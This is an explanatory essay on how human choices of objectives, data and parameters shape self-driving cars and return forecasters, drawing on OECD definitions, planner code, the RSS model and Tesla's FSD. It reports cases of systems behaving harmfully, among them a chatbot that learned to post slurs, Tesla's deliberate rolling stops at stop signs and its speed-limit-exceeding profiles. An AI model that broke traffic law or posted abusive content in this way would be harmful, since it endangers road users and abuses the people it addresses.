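# Human choice of objectives, data and model design in self-driving cars and forecasting systems

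## What does it mean to say that people chose a system's objectives?

A self-driving car is a vehicle whose software does some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking. A return forecaster is a statistical model that estimates how much the price of a share will rise or fall over a coming period, usually to help an investor decide what to buy or sell. Although the car physically moves through traffic and a forecast has no effect until someone trades on it, people say of both systems that they have no aims beyond those that people gave them.

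Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) wrote in *Reframing AI Discourse* that the drive behind a machine's operation "can always be traced back to the choice of a human designer". Even if a machine got its goal from another machine, the chain of design leads back to a person. This is hard to dispute as an account of where a machine's goals come from. How much follows from it depends on what an objective is, and on how a choice made in an office turns into behaviour on a road or in a portfolio.

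### Objectives, models and data

A system's objective is what people build it to achieve, whether the system is a driverless taxi or a model that forecasts next month's return (the percentage gain or loss) on each of 500 shares. Engineers often write an objective as a formula, called an objective function, and have a computer search for whatever makes its value as small or as large as possible. They call the formula a cost or a loss when they want it small and a reward when they want it large. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, calls this arrangement the standard model of AI: "we define the objectives; and the machine does the rest". He adds that other fields use the same approach, with statisticians minimising an expected loss and economists maximising utility or profit.

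For the forecaster, a common loss is the average squared error:

L(θ) = (1/N) × Σ (rᵢ − f(xᵢ, θ))²

Here xᵢ is the information about one share in one month, such as its past prices and the company's profits, and rᵢ is the return that followed. The model f turns this information into a forecast. Its parameters, θ, are adjustable numbers. A simple model has a dozen of them, and a large neural network has millions or more. The N recorded examples are the training data, and the return r, which the model learns to predict, is the target variable. Training means adjusting θ until L is as small as the computer can make it.

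People choose the form of the model, the data and the loss, and the parameters result from those choices rather than being picked one by one. Changing the loss alone can change which parameters are best. Suppose one setting of the parameters misses the returns on two shares by 2 percentage points each, while another gets the first share exactly right and misses the second by 3 points. If the engineers add up the squared errors, the first setting has the lower loss, with 4 + 4 = 8 against 0 + 9 = 9. If they add up the absolute errors instead, the second setting has the lower loss, with 0 + 3 = 3 against 2 + 2 = 4.

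The taxi's planning software can work in a similar way, using a cost function to give each possible path a penalty and choosing the path with the lowest. Suppose the taxi comes up behind a cyclist. Waiting would lose 20 seconds, while overtaking would mean passing rather close, which the function scores as 5 units of closeness. If each second of delay adds 1 point to the penalty and each unit of closeness adds 3, overtaking gets 15 points and waiting gets 20, so the taxi overtakes. If each unit of closeness adds 5 points instead, overtaking gets 25 and the taxi waits. Somebody chose the 3 points per unit that led the taxi to overtake, even though nobody told it to overtake this particular cyclist.

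In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose that for present-day neural networks, a model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture (the layout of the calculations), and a system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. An objective can be built into any of these parts. If a firm adds a rule that no single share may make up more than 2% of its portfolio, that rule is one of the system's objectives even though it is not in the forecasting model.

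### Designers, operators and purposes

More than one group of people makes the choices. "Designer" refers to the people and company that set a system's objective, data, model and limits. "Operator" refers to whoever runs or supervises the system in use, such as a taxi fleet, a driver, or a firm that trades on forecasts. One company can be both. European law makes a similar distinction between providers and deployers, though Sun and colleagues find that unclear definitions of "model" and "system" make it difficult to work out who has which duties. Johnson and Verdicchio include more people still, defining an AI system as the software together with the people who launch it, watch over it and use its output.

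In cars, the operator's job depends on the kind of automation. With driver assistance, the software may steer and control the speed, but a human driver must supervise it and be ready to take over at any moment. In driverless operation, nobody in the vehicle has that task, although remote staff may respond to the car's requests for help. Forecasting has a roughly similar distinction. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) distinguish recommendations, which a person evaluates, from decisions, which take effect without human intervention; a recommendation that a firm applies automatically becomes a decision. A fund manager who reads the forecasts before placing an order is much like the supervising driver, though she may have a day to think while the driver may have only a second. If a firm connects the forecasts straight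 to its order system, nobody reviews them before an order is placed, which is closer to driverless operation.

The Commission also distinguishes a system's objectives from its intended purpose. Objectives are the internal goals of the task the system performs. The intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind, including the setting and the instructions. The forecaster's objective is a small squared error on monthly returns, and its purpose might be to help a pension fund choose shares. It can do well on the objective and still fail the purpose, for instance if it is most accurate on shares too thinly traded for the fund to buy. An operator can also use a system in a way its designer never had in mind, which changes the consequences without changing the objective.

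### How the OECD dropped "human-defined"

The best-known attempt to say this in one sentence comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Its Council adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* on 22 May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The original text defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". On 8 November 2023 the Council revised the definition, replacing the phrase about human-defined objectives with "for explicit or implicit objectives".

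The wording matters because lawmakers copy it. Sun and colleagues reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and 896 academic records, and found that most official definitions descend from the OECD's. In their view, the OECD's successive versions compounded the ambiguities of the earlier ones. Laws have also copied different versions. The European Union's AI Act uses the newer phrase, "explicit or implicit objectives", while the U.S. Code (2024), the compilation of American federal statutes, still defines artificial intelligence by its "human-defined objectives". The European definition does not cover every forecasting system. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines exclude a program that predicts a share's price by always giving the historical average, because its performance does not go beyond a basic statistical rule.

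The OECD explained in a post that it made the change to reflect a scientific consensus that an objective may be explicit, as when a developer programs it directly, or implicit, as when it is contained in a set of rules or when the system can learn new objectives. In one of its examples, programmers have made a self-driving system comply with traffic rules, but the system does not "know" the implicit objective of protecting lives. The OECD (2024) published an explanatory memorandum on the definition the following March. The OECD's *What is AI?*, a post that presents the memorandum's main points, sorts objectives into four kinds. A single system may have several at once.

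Explicit, human-defined objectives are those a developer encodes directly, for instance as an objective function. The forecaster's squared error and the taxi's path cost are both examples.

Other objectives are implicit in rules. The OECD's example is a driving system with the rule "If the traffic light is red, stop." The designer knows the rule's purpose, such as obeying the law or avoiding accidents, but that purpose appears nowhere in the software. A forecasting system might likewise contain the rule "sell any share that has fallen by 10%", with no mention of the wish to limit losses. Following such a rule does not always serve its purpose. If a signal fails and stays red all night, the rule keeps the car waiting, although neither safety nor, in many places, the law requires it to.

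Objectives can also be implicit in training data. In this case, nobody programs the ultimate objective, and the system acquires it by learning to emulate examples. The OECD mentions large language models, which learn to imitate human writing. The same holds for a car that engineers train on recordings of human drivers, a method known as imitation learning. A forecasting model could likewise learn to reproduce the published estimates of stock analysts instead of actual returns. If the analysts shade their estimates upwards to stay on good terms with the companies they cover, the model will learn to shade its own upwards too, even though nobody programmed it to do so.

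The last kind is an objective that is not fully known in advance. Some systems learn what their users want through interaction, as when a recommender system gradually narrows down one person's preferences. A taxi might adjust its braking in response to passengers' complaints, or an investment tool might work out a client's tolerance for risk from the proposals the client rejects. Russell proposes building AI in general this way. He thinks people can seldom specify their objectives completely and correctly, so he wants machines to start out uncertain about human preferences and to use human behaviour as evidence of them. Even then, the designer chooses that the machine should serve preferences and what counts as evidence of them, while the users supply the preferences themselves.

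The European Commission adds that one may deduce implicit objectives from a system's behaviour. This is less reliable than it sounds, because the same behaviour usually fits several objectives. A car could stop at every red light because its developers wanted it to obey the law, protect its passengers or avoid fines for the company, and an observer at the roadside cannot tell which. Only the people who wrote the rule can say what it was for, and if the system learned the objective from data, there may be no one who can explain it.

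### Traceable and intended

According to the same OECD post, the setting of objectives, including implicit ones, can always be traced back to the person who started the system's development. The 2023 revision therefore does not concede that machines have begun to set their own aims. The post adds that some systems can develop implicit sub-objectives and that some set objectives for other systems, so a person starts the process but does not necessarily set every objective in it. The OECD's wording is also looser than Johnson and Verdicchio's. They trace a machine's drive to a designer's choice, whereas the OECD's phrase covers whoever started the project.

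The post also acknowledges that when the objective is implicit in training data, "the human engineer may not know what objectives are implicit in the data". (The post carries a disclaimer that its opinions are not necessarily the OECD's official views.) The two statements are compatible only because "traceable to a person" means something weaker than "intended by a person". A behaviour is traceable to someone if the system would have behaved differently without a choice they made, but it is intended only if they also had that behaviour in mind and wanted it.

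Suppose an engineer trains the share forecaster on data from a single decade because those data were clean and cheap. Prices mostly rose in that decade, so the model forecasts gains for nearly every share. Her choice of years caused this optimism, though she did not want it and may not have noticed it.

Johnson and Verdicchio answer such worries by pointing out that people also set the limits within which a machine can surprise them. The owner of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, cannot predict its path, but it will not climb the walls because it has no parts for climbing. They argue that systems that learn also stay within the limits of their program and hardware, whatever they learn. This is right, but how reassuring it is depends on the machine. A self-driving car can kill someone using only its steering, brakes and motor, so nearly every accident worth fearing falls within the limits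 its designers set. A forecasting system can only output numbers, so the limit that matters is how much money its operator lets depend on them.

Since "people chose it" covers so much, it helps to separate four ways in which a behaviour can be related to human choice.

- *Stated*: someone wrote the behaviour in. Johnson and Verdicchio imagine a trading program that buys shares in the best company available and, when two companies tie, takes the first in alphabetical order. The designers put that tie-break in the code.
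- *Implied*: the behaviour follows from rules or data that someone selected, though nobody wrote it down. The car that sits all night at the broken signal is an example.
- *Accepted*: people knew of the behaviour and tolerated it. Engineers may find that a car sometimes brakes for a drifting plastic bag, and leave it that way because a less sensitive setting would miss some real obstacles.
- *Unforeseen*: nobody knew of the behaviour beforehand. Microsoft had to take a Twitter bot offline after it learned racial slurs from users and began to tweet them.

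These four categories can overlap, because stated and implied describe how a behaviour got into the system, while accepted and unforeseen describe what people knew about it. The long wait at the broken signal is implied. It is also unforeseen if no one on the team thought about broken signals, or accepted if someone did and decided that remote staff could deal with them. The answer can differ from person to person. The company that sells the share forecaster may know that the training data come from one good decade, while the firm that trades on it does not. The answer can also change over time, since a fault is no longer unforeseen once a company has learned of it and left it in place.

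Behaviour that designers did not foresee may still have been foreseeable. Johnson and Verdicchio think that Microsoft's designers might have prevented the bot's slurs by testing for them or by watching it more closely in its first hours. A judgement about whether anyone should answer for such behaviour has to consider what people could have found out as well as what they knew.

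## Where do engineers decide how a self-driving car behaves?

Human choices are easiest to find in a modular system, where engineers have split the driving software into separate parts that perceive the surroundings, predict what other road users will do and plan the car's path. (An end-to-end system uses one trained network for the whole job.) Each part has settings, many of which are plain numbers in a file. Anyone can read such files in two open-source projects: Apollo, from the Chinese technology company Baidu, and Autoware, maintained by the Autoware Foundation. According to *Parameters*, a page of Autoware's documentation, each program reads its values from a parameter file when it starts, and users may need to change them to suit their application.

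### From sensors to steering

Suppose a driverless taxi is travelling along a two-lane street at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). A large puddle covers its lane ahead, and a van is waiting to pull out of a side street. Over the next second, the taxi's software has to detect the puddle and the van, predict what the van will do, choose a path and turn the wheels.

The perception software first turns readings from cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects. Engineers decide in advance which kinds of object can appear on the list. One of Autoware's detectors has seven classes: car, truck, bus, bicycle, pedestrian, traffic cone and barrier. It has no class for dogs or puddles. If engineers want the taxi to treat a puddle differently from dry road, they have to add a puddle class or detect water in some other way. The investigation of the Uber test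 car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 also examined object classes.

The detector gives each object a confidence score, and engineers set the score below which the software ignores an object. Autoware's default minimum for this detector is 0.1 for every class. The file has a separate entry for each class in each of four distance bands, so an engineer could require a higher score for a distant traffic cone than for a nearby pedestrian. Autoware's *lidar centerpoint* gives a default of 0.4 for another detector, though scores from different networks are not directly comparable. With the same detector, an object that scores 0.3 reaches the planner if the threshold is 0.1 but not if it is 0.4. With a lower threshold, the software misses fewer real objects, but the car brakes more often for things that are not there.

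Next, the software predicts where the other road users will go. The van might wait, turn towards the taxi or turn away from it, so the software may predict several paths for it. Engineers have to decide which of these paths the taxi must keep clear of. Autoware has an option that makes a lane change take account of all the predicted paths. A single switch used to turn on this option and two related ones by default, but version 2.0.0 moved the option to a parameter file for lane changes. A taxi that allows for every predicted path will wait more often than one that allows only for the most likely path, but the second taxi risks a collision when the van does something else.

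The planner then chooses a path and a speed, and the control software converts them into steering, acceleration and braking. *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner of this type that Baidu had installed in dozens of vehicles. By May 2018 these vehicles had driven themselves about 68,000 kilometres in tests. The planner plans at least eight seconds or 200 metres ahead. The system can react to an emergency within 100 milliseconds, so software like this could revise the taxi's path several times within our one second.

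Engineers also need to choose a fallback manoeuvre for when something fails. Braking to a stop in the lane may be acceptable on a quiet street but dangerous on a level crossing, while pulling over takes longer and needs working sensors. In Baidu's system, if the software that feeds the planner stops working normally, a safety module immediately starts an emergency response and warns humans. With driver assistance, the fallback also has to deal with a driver who does not react. According to *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, the chapter of Tesla's owner's manual on its most advanced driver-assistance system, the car then sounds a continuous chime, turns on its warning flashers and slows to a complete stop.

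The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which designers intend a driving system. Tesla's is broad. Owners can use Full Self-Driving (FSD) on any type of road and switch it on at any speed below 85 mph (140 km/h), although Tesla warns that they may have to intervene on narrow roads with oncoming cars, in construction zones and at complex intersections. The driver is supposed to handle whatever the software cannot. A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so its designers have to exclude the places it cannot handle alone.

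### Adding up the costs of a path

As in the earlier example of the cyclist, the planner takes the path with the lowest total cost, which is a weighted sum:

J = Σ wᵢcᵢ

Each cᵢ measures one undesirable feature of the path, such as harsh braking or closeness to a parked car, and wᵢ is the weight engineers give it.

Suppose that driving through the puddle carries a penalty of 4, and that going around it, by crossing into the empty oncoming lane, carries a penalty equal to a weight w. The taxi crosses if the engineers set w at 3 and drives through the water if they set it at 5. The behaviour changes at w = 4, although no rule in the code covers puddles and lanes together.

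This makes weights awkward to tune. An engineer who raises w to 5 because passengers disliked swerving around puddles also stops the taxi from swerving around a fallen branch, if hitting the branch also has a penalty of 4. Improving the car's behavior in one scene can worsen it in another that nobody was checking. A written objective can also reward the wrong thing.

Baidu's planner, as Fan and colleagues describe it, lays out rows of points on the road ahead, joins them into candidate paths and searches for the one with the best score. That path also determines which side of an obstacle the car passes on. The software then smooths the path and calculates a speed for it. It does this for every lane the car could use, then compares the lanes.

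A path's penalty has three parts. The first is for lack of smoothness, with separate weights for how far the path's direction departs from the lane's, how sharply the path bends and how quickly the bend changes. The second is for obstacles. It is zero while the car stays beyond a set distance, rises as the car gets closer, and jumps inside a safety buffer to a value so large that it rules the path out in practice. The third is for straying from an ideal line, usually the centre of the lane, and is high if the car leaves the road. Engineers chose the weights, the set distance and the size of the buffer.

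The weights alone don't show how much each goal matters, because the software multiplies each weight by a cost that has its own scale. *Lattice Planner规划算法权重*, a Chinese developer's blog post, reproduces default weights from the code of another Apollo planner: 10 for sideways comfort, 10 for progress along the road and 5 for collisions. These numbers don't mean that Baidu thought comfort twice as important as not crashing, since a weight of 5 on a cost that runs into the hundreds matters far more than a weight of 10 on a cost that stays below 1.

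Fan and colleagues treat traffic law as a "non-negotiable hard constraint" and allow trade-offs only in matters such as yielding, overtaking and steering around obstacles.

### Ranked rules

A strict ban causes trouble when a car cannot obey every rule at once. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the law forbids crossing the centre line, a car that treats the law as absolute has to wait behind the lorry. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed ranking the rules instead. They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv, and used the method in its cars.

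A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule is a function that scores how badly a possible course of events, including the movements of everyone else on the road, breaks the rule, with zero meaning full compliance. When every rule is ranked above or below every other, the software compares two courses of events on the top rule first and prefers the one that breaks it less. It moves to the next rule only if they tie.

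If engineers rank "stay in your lane" above "avoid puddles", the taxi will never cross the line to avoid a puddle, however deep it is. With a weighted sum, it would cross if crossing the line added a penalty of w = 5 and driving through the puddle added 6.

Engineers still have to decide how each rule measures a violation. Censi and colleagues give the example of a 45 km/h speed limit. If the rule returns 1 whenever the car goes over the limit and 0 otherwise, speeding for ten minutes counts as no worse than speeding for one second. If the rule returns the length of time above the limit, a car that has to speed will keep that time short. If the rule multiplies that time by the highest excess speed, the car will also limit how far it goes over.

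Researchers tried different rankings of driving rules on the planner of nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe. In one test, the car had to pass a stationary vehicle. When lane-keeping ranked above clearance, the car stayed in its lane and left less room than the clearance rule required. When the researchers swapped the two rules, it crossed the lane boundary and left more room.

In another test, the researchers made a collision unavoidable. They gave the planner false input showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving slowly towards it. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second, and they limited its braking so that it could not stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room for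 braking and so lowered the speed of impact. When the rulebook gave priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way, at a higher speed. This behaviour followed from the order of two rules, without any explicit instruction to hit that vehicle.

Even when developers rank a car's driving rules, they can place several at the same level and combine them into a weighted sum. In a test of a lane change near an intersection, the choice of one weight changed the car's path. Some settings can also come from data. Censi and colleagues suggest learning the minimum clearance from recorded driving, so that the car adapts to local habits, while the higher-ranked safety rules stay fixed.

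Their production code had about 15 rules, for cars that drove themselves within a limited area. They estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They also thought that national or global regulation should set the most important priorities, those on safety and liability, after a public debate, and wrote that "it should not be up to engineers to choose these important aspects". This view is reasonable, but until a regulator ranks the rules, engineers at companies whose cars are already on the road have to rank them.

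### The safe following distance

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driving technology company, wanted to turn part of this problem into a formula that regulators could adopt. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), formalises five common-sense rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on your right of way, be careful where you cannot see far, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

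They preferred proof to test driving because test driving takes too long. By their figures, human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours. Showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. They aimed for a car that never causes an accident, because no car can avoid every accident. For example, a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if a neighbouring car swerves into it.

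For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is:

d = v_r t + a t²/2 + (v_r + a t)²/(2 b_min) − v_f²/(2 b_max)

The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f. The formula describes a bad case in which the front car suddenly brakes at b_max, the hardest braking that the rear car is designed to allow for. The rear car takes a time t to respond, and may be accelerating at a rate a while it does. It then brakes at b_min, the least braking it is designed to apply. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car travels before it stops, and the last term is the distance the front car travels before it stops. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

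As an example, two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². If the rear car's braking b_min is assumed to be 4 m/s², the gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If b_min is assumed to be 6 m/s², the third term falls to 36.75 and the gap to 22 metres, which is 18 metres shorter.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car will never hit the one in front if it starts from a safe gap and brakes as required whenever the gap becomes too small. The proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than b_max and never reverses. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a version of the proof for motion along the lane that its authors checked with a theorem prover, a program that verifies each logical step. This is strong evidence that the mathematics is right, but it doesn't show that the numbers, such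 as b_max, are right.

Suppose engineers set b_min at 6 m/s² and the taxi follows 22 metres behind another car, but the road is wet and the taxi can brake at only 4 m/s². If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and everything else matches the formula's worst case, the taxi will hit the stopped car at about 12 metres per second, or 44 km/h, even though its software followed the formula throughout.

Very cautious values also cause problems. If b_max were infinite, as though any car ahead might stop instantly, the 40-metre gap would grow to 65 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set the values, which could differ for wet or icy roads and for robotic and human drivers. Until then, whoever configures the car decides how much bad behaviour by others it should be ready for. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as a line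 between acceptable, assertive driving and unacceptable, aggressive driving, and calls the distinction social because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

### Tesla's rolling stop

Tesla once programmed its cars to break a traffic rule on purpose. Many American drivers do not quite stop at a stop sign if the junction looks clear. On 20 October 2020, Tesla sent a software update with a "rolling stop" function to the small group of owners who were then testing FSD Beta, an earlier version of its FSD system. The function applied at all-way stops, intersections where every driver has to stop. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions, all of which had to hold before a car would roll through:

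- the owner had enabled the function in the FSD Beta profile settings
- the car was approaching an all-way stop
- it was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h)
- it detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there
- it had sufficient visibility
- every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car stopped completely. Of the four ways behaviour can relate to human choice, this behaviour was stated, to a tenth of a mile per hour. Its safety still depended on other choices in the software, because "no pedestrians detected" is only as reliable as the detector, and someone had to decide which pedestrians were relevant.

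The function stayed in use for 15 months. By late January 2022, nearly 60,000 cars in the United States had FSD Beta, up from a few thousand at the end of September, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal. Tesla met the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), twice that month. On 20 January, Tesla decided to issue a recall, which is a maker's formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy. It covered 53,822 vehicles, and the remedy was a software update that turned the function off.

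Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" and that the car slowed to about 2 mph and carried on if the view was clear. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries caused by the function. That is some evidence that it was safe, but for most of the time it was in use, only a few thousand cars had it, so a rare kind of crash might not have happened yet.

NHTSA replied, without relying on crashes, that federal law forbids makers to sell vehicles with defects that pose an unreasonable risk, "including intentional design choices that are unsafe". The defect here was software doing exactly what Tesla's engineers had written, so Tesla put the share of affected vehicles with the defect at 100%. The function also appeared to break state laws that require a full stop. Tesla never formally adopted Musk's position, and in its letter to owners, *Important Safety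 Recall*, the company states that it has decided that a safety defect exists.

### Driving styles for owners

Owners had a part in the rolling stop, because they had to turn it on by choosing a driving style. InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes* describes three styles, Chill, Average and Assertive, and reports that both Average and Assertive allowed rolling stops, whereas the Reuters report mentions only Assertive. Each style controls several behaviors, so an owner who wanted brisker lane changes could get rolling stops as well.

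Tesla has since changed what owners can choose. An earlier edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* let them pick Chill, Standard or Hurry, and separately set the percentage by which the car could exceed the speed limit. In autumn 2025 Tesla added two profiles, Sloth (the slowest) and Mad Max (the fastest). According to the release notes, which Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20* reproduces, more assertive profiles have higher maximum speeds, and the scroll wheel on the steering wheel now selects a profile rather than an exact speed.

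NHTSA soon asked Tesla about its "Mad Max" driver assistance mode, after drivers reported on social media that it could exceed posted speed limits. Shepardson (2025) reported in *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* that the agency added that the human behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for driving the vehicle and obeying traffic law. Tesla had reposted a message recommending the mode to people running late.

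In January, Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) reported that Sloth had become the default speed profile for new users and that Tesla had defined all five profiles in its manual for the first time. The definitions contain almost no numbers. Sloth drives under the speed limit, Standard drives at "normal speed" and follows the flow of traffic, and Mad Max drives faster and changes lanes more often than Hurry. The car also uses navigation data, the speed of surrounding traffic, posted limits and past data from other Teslas. Owners therefore choose how fast the car drives only in relative terms, and Tesla decides what each profile means in miles per hour.

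Tesla's driving profiles also behave differently from one update to the next, according to IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复 FSD 用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满*, a Chinese news report of August 2026. Some owners found Standard too fast, while others found that even Mad Max sometimes drove below the speed limit. Many wanted their maximum speed setting back. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, indicated that it would not return and called it an "anti pattern", a programmers' term for a common solution that does more harm than good. Owners still pay any speeding fines but have lost the one control that could reliably prevent them, though Elluswamy may be right that a fixed maximum makes the car drive clumsily.

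The menu also varies by country. In June 2026, The Driven, an Australian site, listed only four profiles in the version it tested, and Mad Max was not among them. In the Dutch edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, owners still set a speed offset, and they must watch a tutorial and pass a quiz before using the system.

The Swedish Transport Administration recommended that European Union countries vote against approving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) until Tesla removes the system's ability to speed, according to Teslarati's *Tesla faces Full Self-Driving pushback in EU over 'speeding'* (June 2026), which cites a Reuters story. The agency believes that letting automated systems routinely exceed legal limits risks undermining both the law and the safety benefits of automation. Under its proposal, neither Tesla nor the driver could choose to let the system speed. By October, eight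 EU countries had approved FSD individually, and the EU-wide vote had been delayed until December at the earliest, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD changed its mind mid-intersection, and it may have saved a life* (2026).

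## Who chooses the aims of a car that learns from human driving?

Tesla's engineers had written the rolling-stop function, so they could turn it off with one software update. The company's later software has no such function. In August 2023, Elon Musk livestreamed a drive in a car running FSD version 12, in which a neural network trained on video of human driving replaces written rules. According to *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023), Musk said that version 11 had more than 300,000 lines of C++ code, that version 12 had "basically none of that", and that it had no line of code for stopping at stop signs. At one junction, the car slowed down for a stop sign but rolled over the painted line without stopping.

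No engineer had written that rolling stop. It still depended on choices that people had made about the recordings and the training.

### Learning to match a driver

Imitation learning starts with recordings. While a person drives, the car stores what its cameras and other sensors pick up, along with the steering, acceleration and braking. Each moment gives a pair: a situation xᵢ and the action aᵢ that the driver took. Engineers choose which clips to keep and how much weight wᵢ to give each one. Training then sets the network's parameters θ to minimise this loss:

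L(θ) = Σ wᵢ (aᵢ − f(xᵢ, θ))²

This objective uses the same squared error as the share forecaster, with a driver's action in place of a return, plus the weights. The engineers test the trained network, collect more clips of the situations it handled badly, and train it again.

Developers cannot rely on recordings to test the network, because a human was always in control when they were made. If the network lets the car drift 20 centimetres towards the kerb, its next error may be larger, because careful drivers seldom drift like that and the network has had few examples of how to recover. Researchers call this problem distributional shift. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, name DAgger as the most widely used remedy. With DAgger, the network drives, and a human expert then supplies the right actions for the situations it got into.

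The loss measures only how much the network's driving differs from the recorded driver's, with no term for safety or the law. If a recorded driver runs a red light, a network that stops has a higher loss on that clip than one that copies the driver exactly. The car's behavior therefore depends on which drivers the engineers include and how heavily they weight each one.

### Which clips to keep

Tesla has far more driving to choose from than it can use. In a conference talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) put the fleet's output at 500 years of driving, more than the company could ever store. In a later talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) said that the fleet can produce this much every day. According to Teslarati, Musk has written that only one mile in 10,000 is useful for training. If the same share of driving time were useful,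 the fleet would produce about 18 days of useful driving each day.

Cars in the fleet use several kinds of trigger to detect useful moments. Some are explicit rules, some are small networks that detect one type of scene, and some compare the driving network's prediction with what the human did. Elluswamy mentions school buses and crossing fire engines as scenes worth collecting.

A trigger for school buses will pick up both drivers who stopped for the bus and drivers who went past it, so somebody also has to judge which driving is good enough to copy. Before the release of version 12, Tesla's network had processed 10 million clips from the best drivers available, according to Teslarati. In Europe, Tesla also records its own staff. It describes this "Golden Manual" data, which trained operators collect by driving the car themselves, in *Article 39*, a web page of evidence for its application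 for exemptions from European rules. The operators had driven 1,953,566 miles, including 201,507 in Germany. Tesla says there that the network imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans".

Reuters (2026) interviewed nine people who used to label driving videos for Tesla. Hundreds of labelers in a Utah office mark incidents of good and bad driving and pass problems to engineers. Five of the nine said priorities shifted with directives from Musk and the engineers. Four said managers often started projects in response to news reports or social media posts, such as reports that Teslas had failed to stop at railway crossings. Five said FSD clips regularly showed speeding, which engineers and other superiors treated as a low priority. The labelers saw only the clips that managers assigned to them. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions.

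If their account is right, people at Tesla accepted the speeding, since they knew about it and chose to work on other things first. Labelers have some say in what counts as good driving, but the people who decide what labelers look at have more.

### The case for learning values from people

Elluswamy thinks that learning from people is better than writing objectives down. He said in 2025 that Tesla used to build modular software and found that "codifying human values is really difficult". A car approaching an obstacle can brake early, which is smooth but slow, or late, which is quick but uncomfortable. The right moment depends on the car's speed, and he doubts that anyone can write it in code very well.

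A Tesla vice president's favourite example is a puddle on a two-way road. A car should normally stay out of the oncoming lane, but using that lane to avoid the water makes sense if it is empty and the driver can see far ahead. He calls this a "tiny trolley problem", after the philosophers' puzzle about whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes a post in which he wrote that cars constantly face such problems and that robots pick up people's values when engineers train them on recordings of people.

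He also showed a video of a Tesla waiting for chickens to cross the road, including one straggler, and another of a Tesla reversing and driving around geese that were standing still. He joked that with separate perception and prediction software, engineers would need a "chicken leg detector" to tell which birds meant to cross.

The first half of this argument is convincing. In the earlier puddle sum, whether the taxi crossed the line depended on one weight. To match Elluswamy's example, engineers would have to add terms for visibility and oncoming traffic, each with a weight that also worked in every other scene. They could do this, but it would be slow, and they would probably miss things that any driver notices at a glance.

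The second half also assumes that people drive as they think people should. Recordings contain what drivers did, including when they were late or looking at a phone. Elluswamy partly accepted this in June, when he said in a second talk also titled *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026) that some humans are dangerous drivers who "do horrible things for no good reason". The values he wants the network to learn must then be those of selected drivers, and Tesla needs a standard for selecting them before training starts. The recordings also leave out the values of other people, such as a cyclist whom a driver passes too closely, because the recorded action is the driver's.

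Driving habits also differ between countries. Elluswamy said in the same talk that Tesla had "literally zero China data" when it first shipped the software there, which he cited as evidence that the network generalises well. It also means that Chinese owners got software that had learned its driving habits from drivers in other countries.

### One full stop in 200

During the 2023 livestream, Elluswamy said that only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs, citing data Tesla had analysed. Kothari does not explain how Tesla defined a stop or which drivers it counted, so the figure is rough. Even if the true share were ten times higher, a network that copied ordinary drivers would rarely stop completely.

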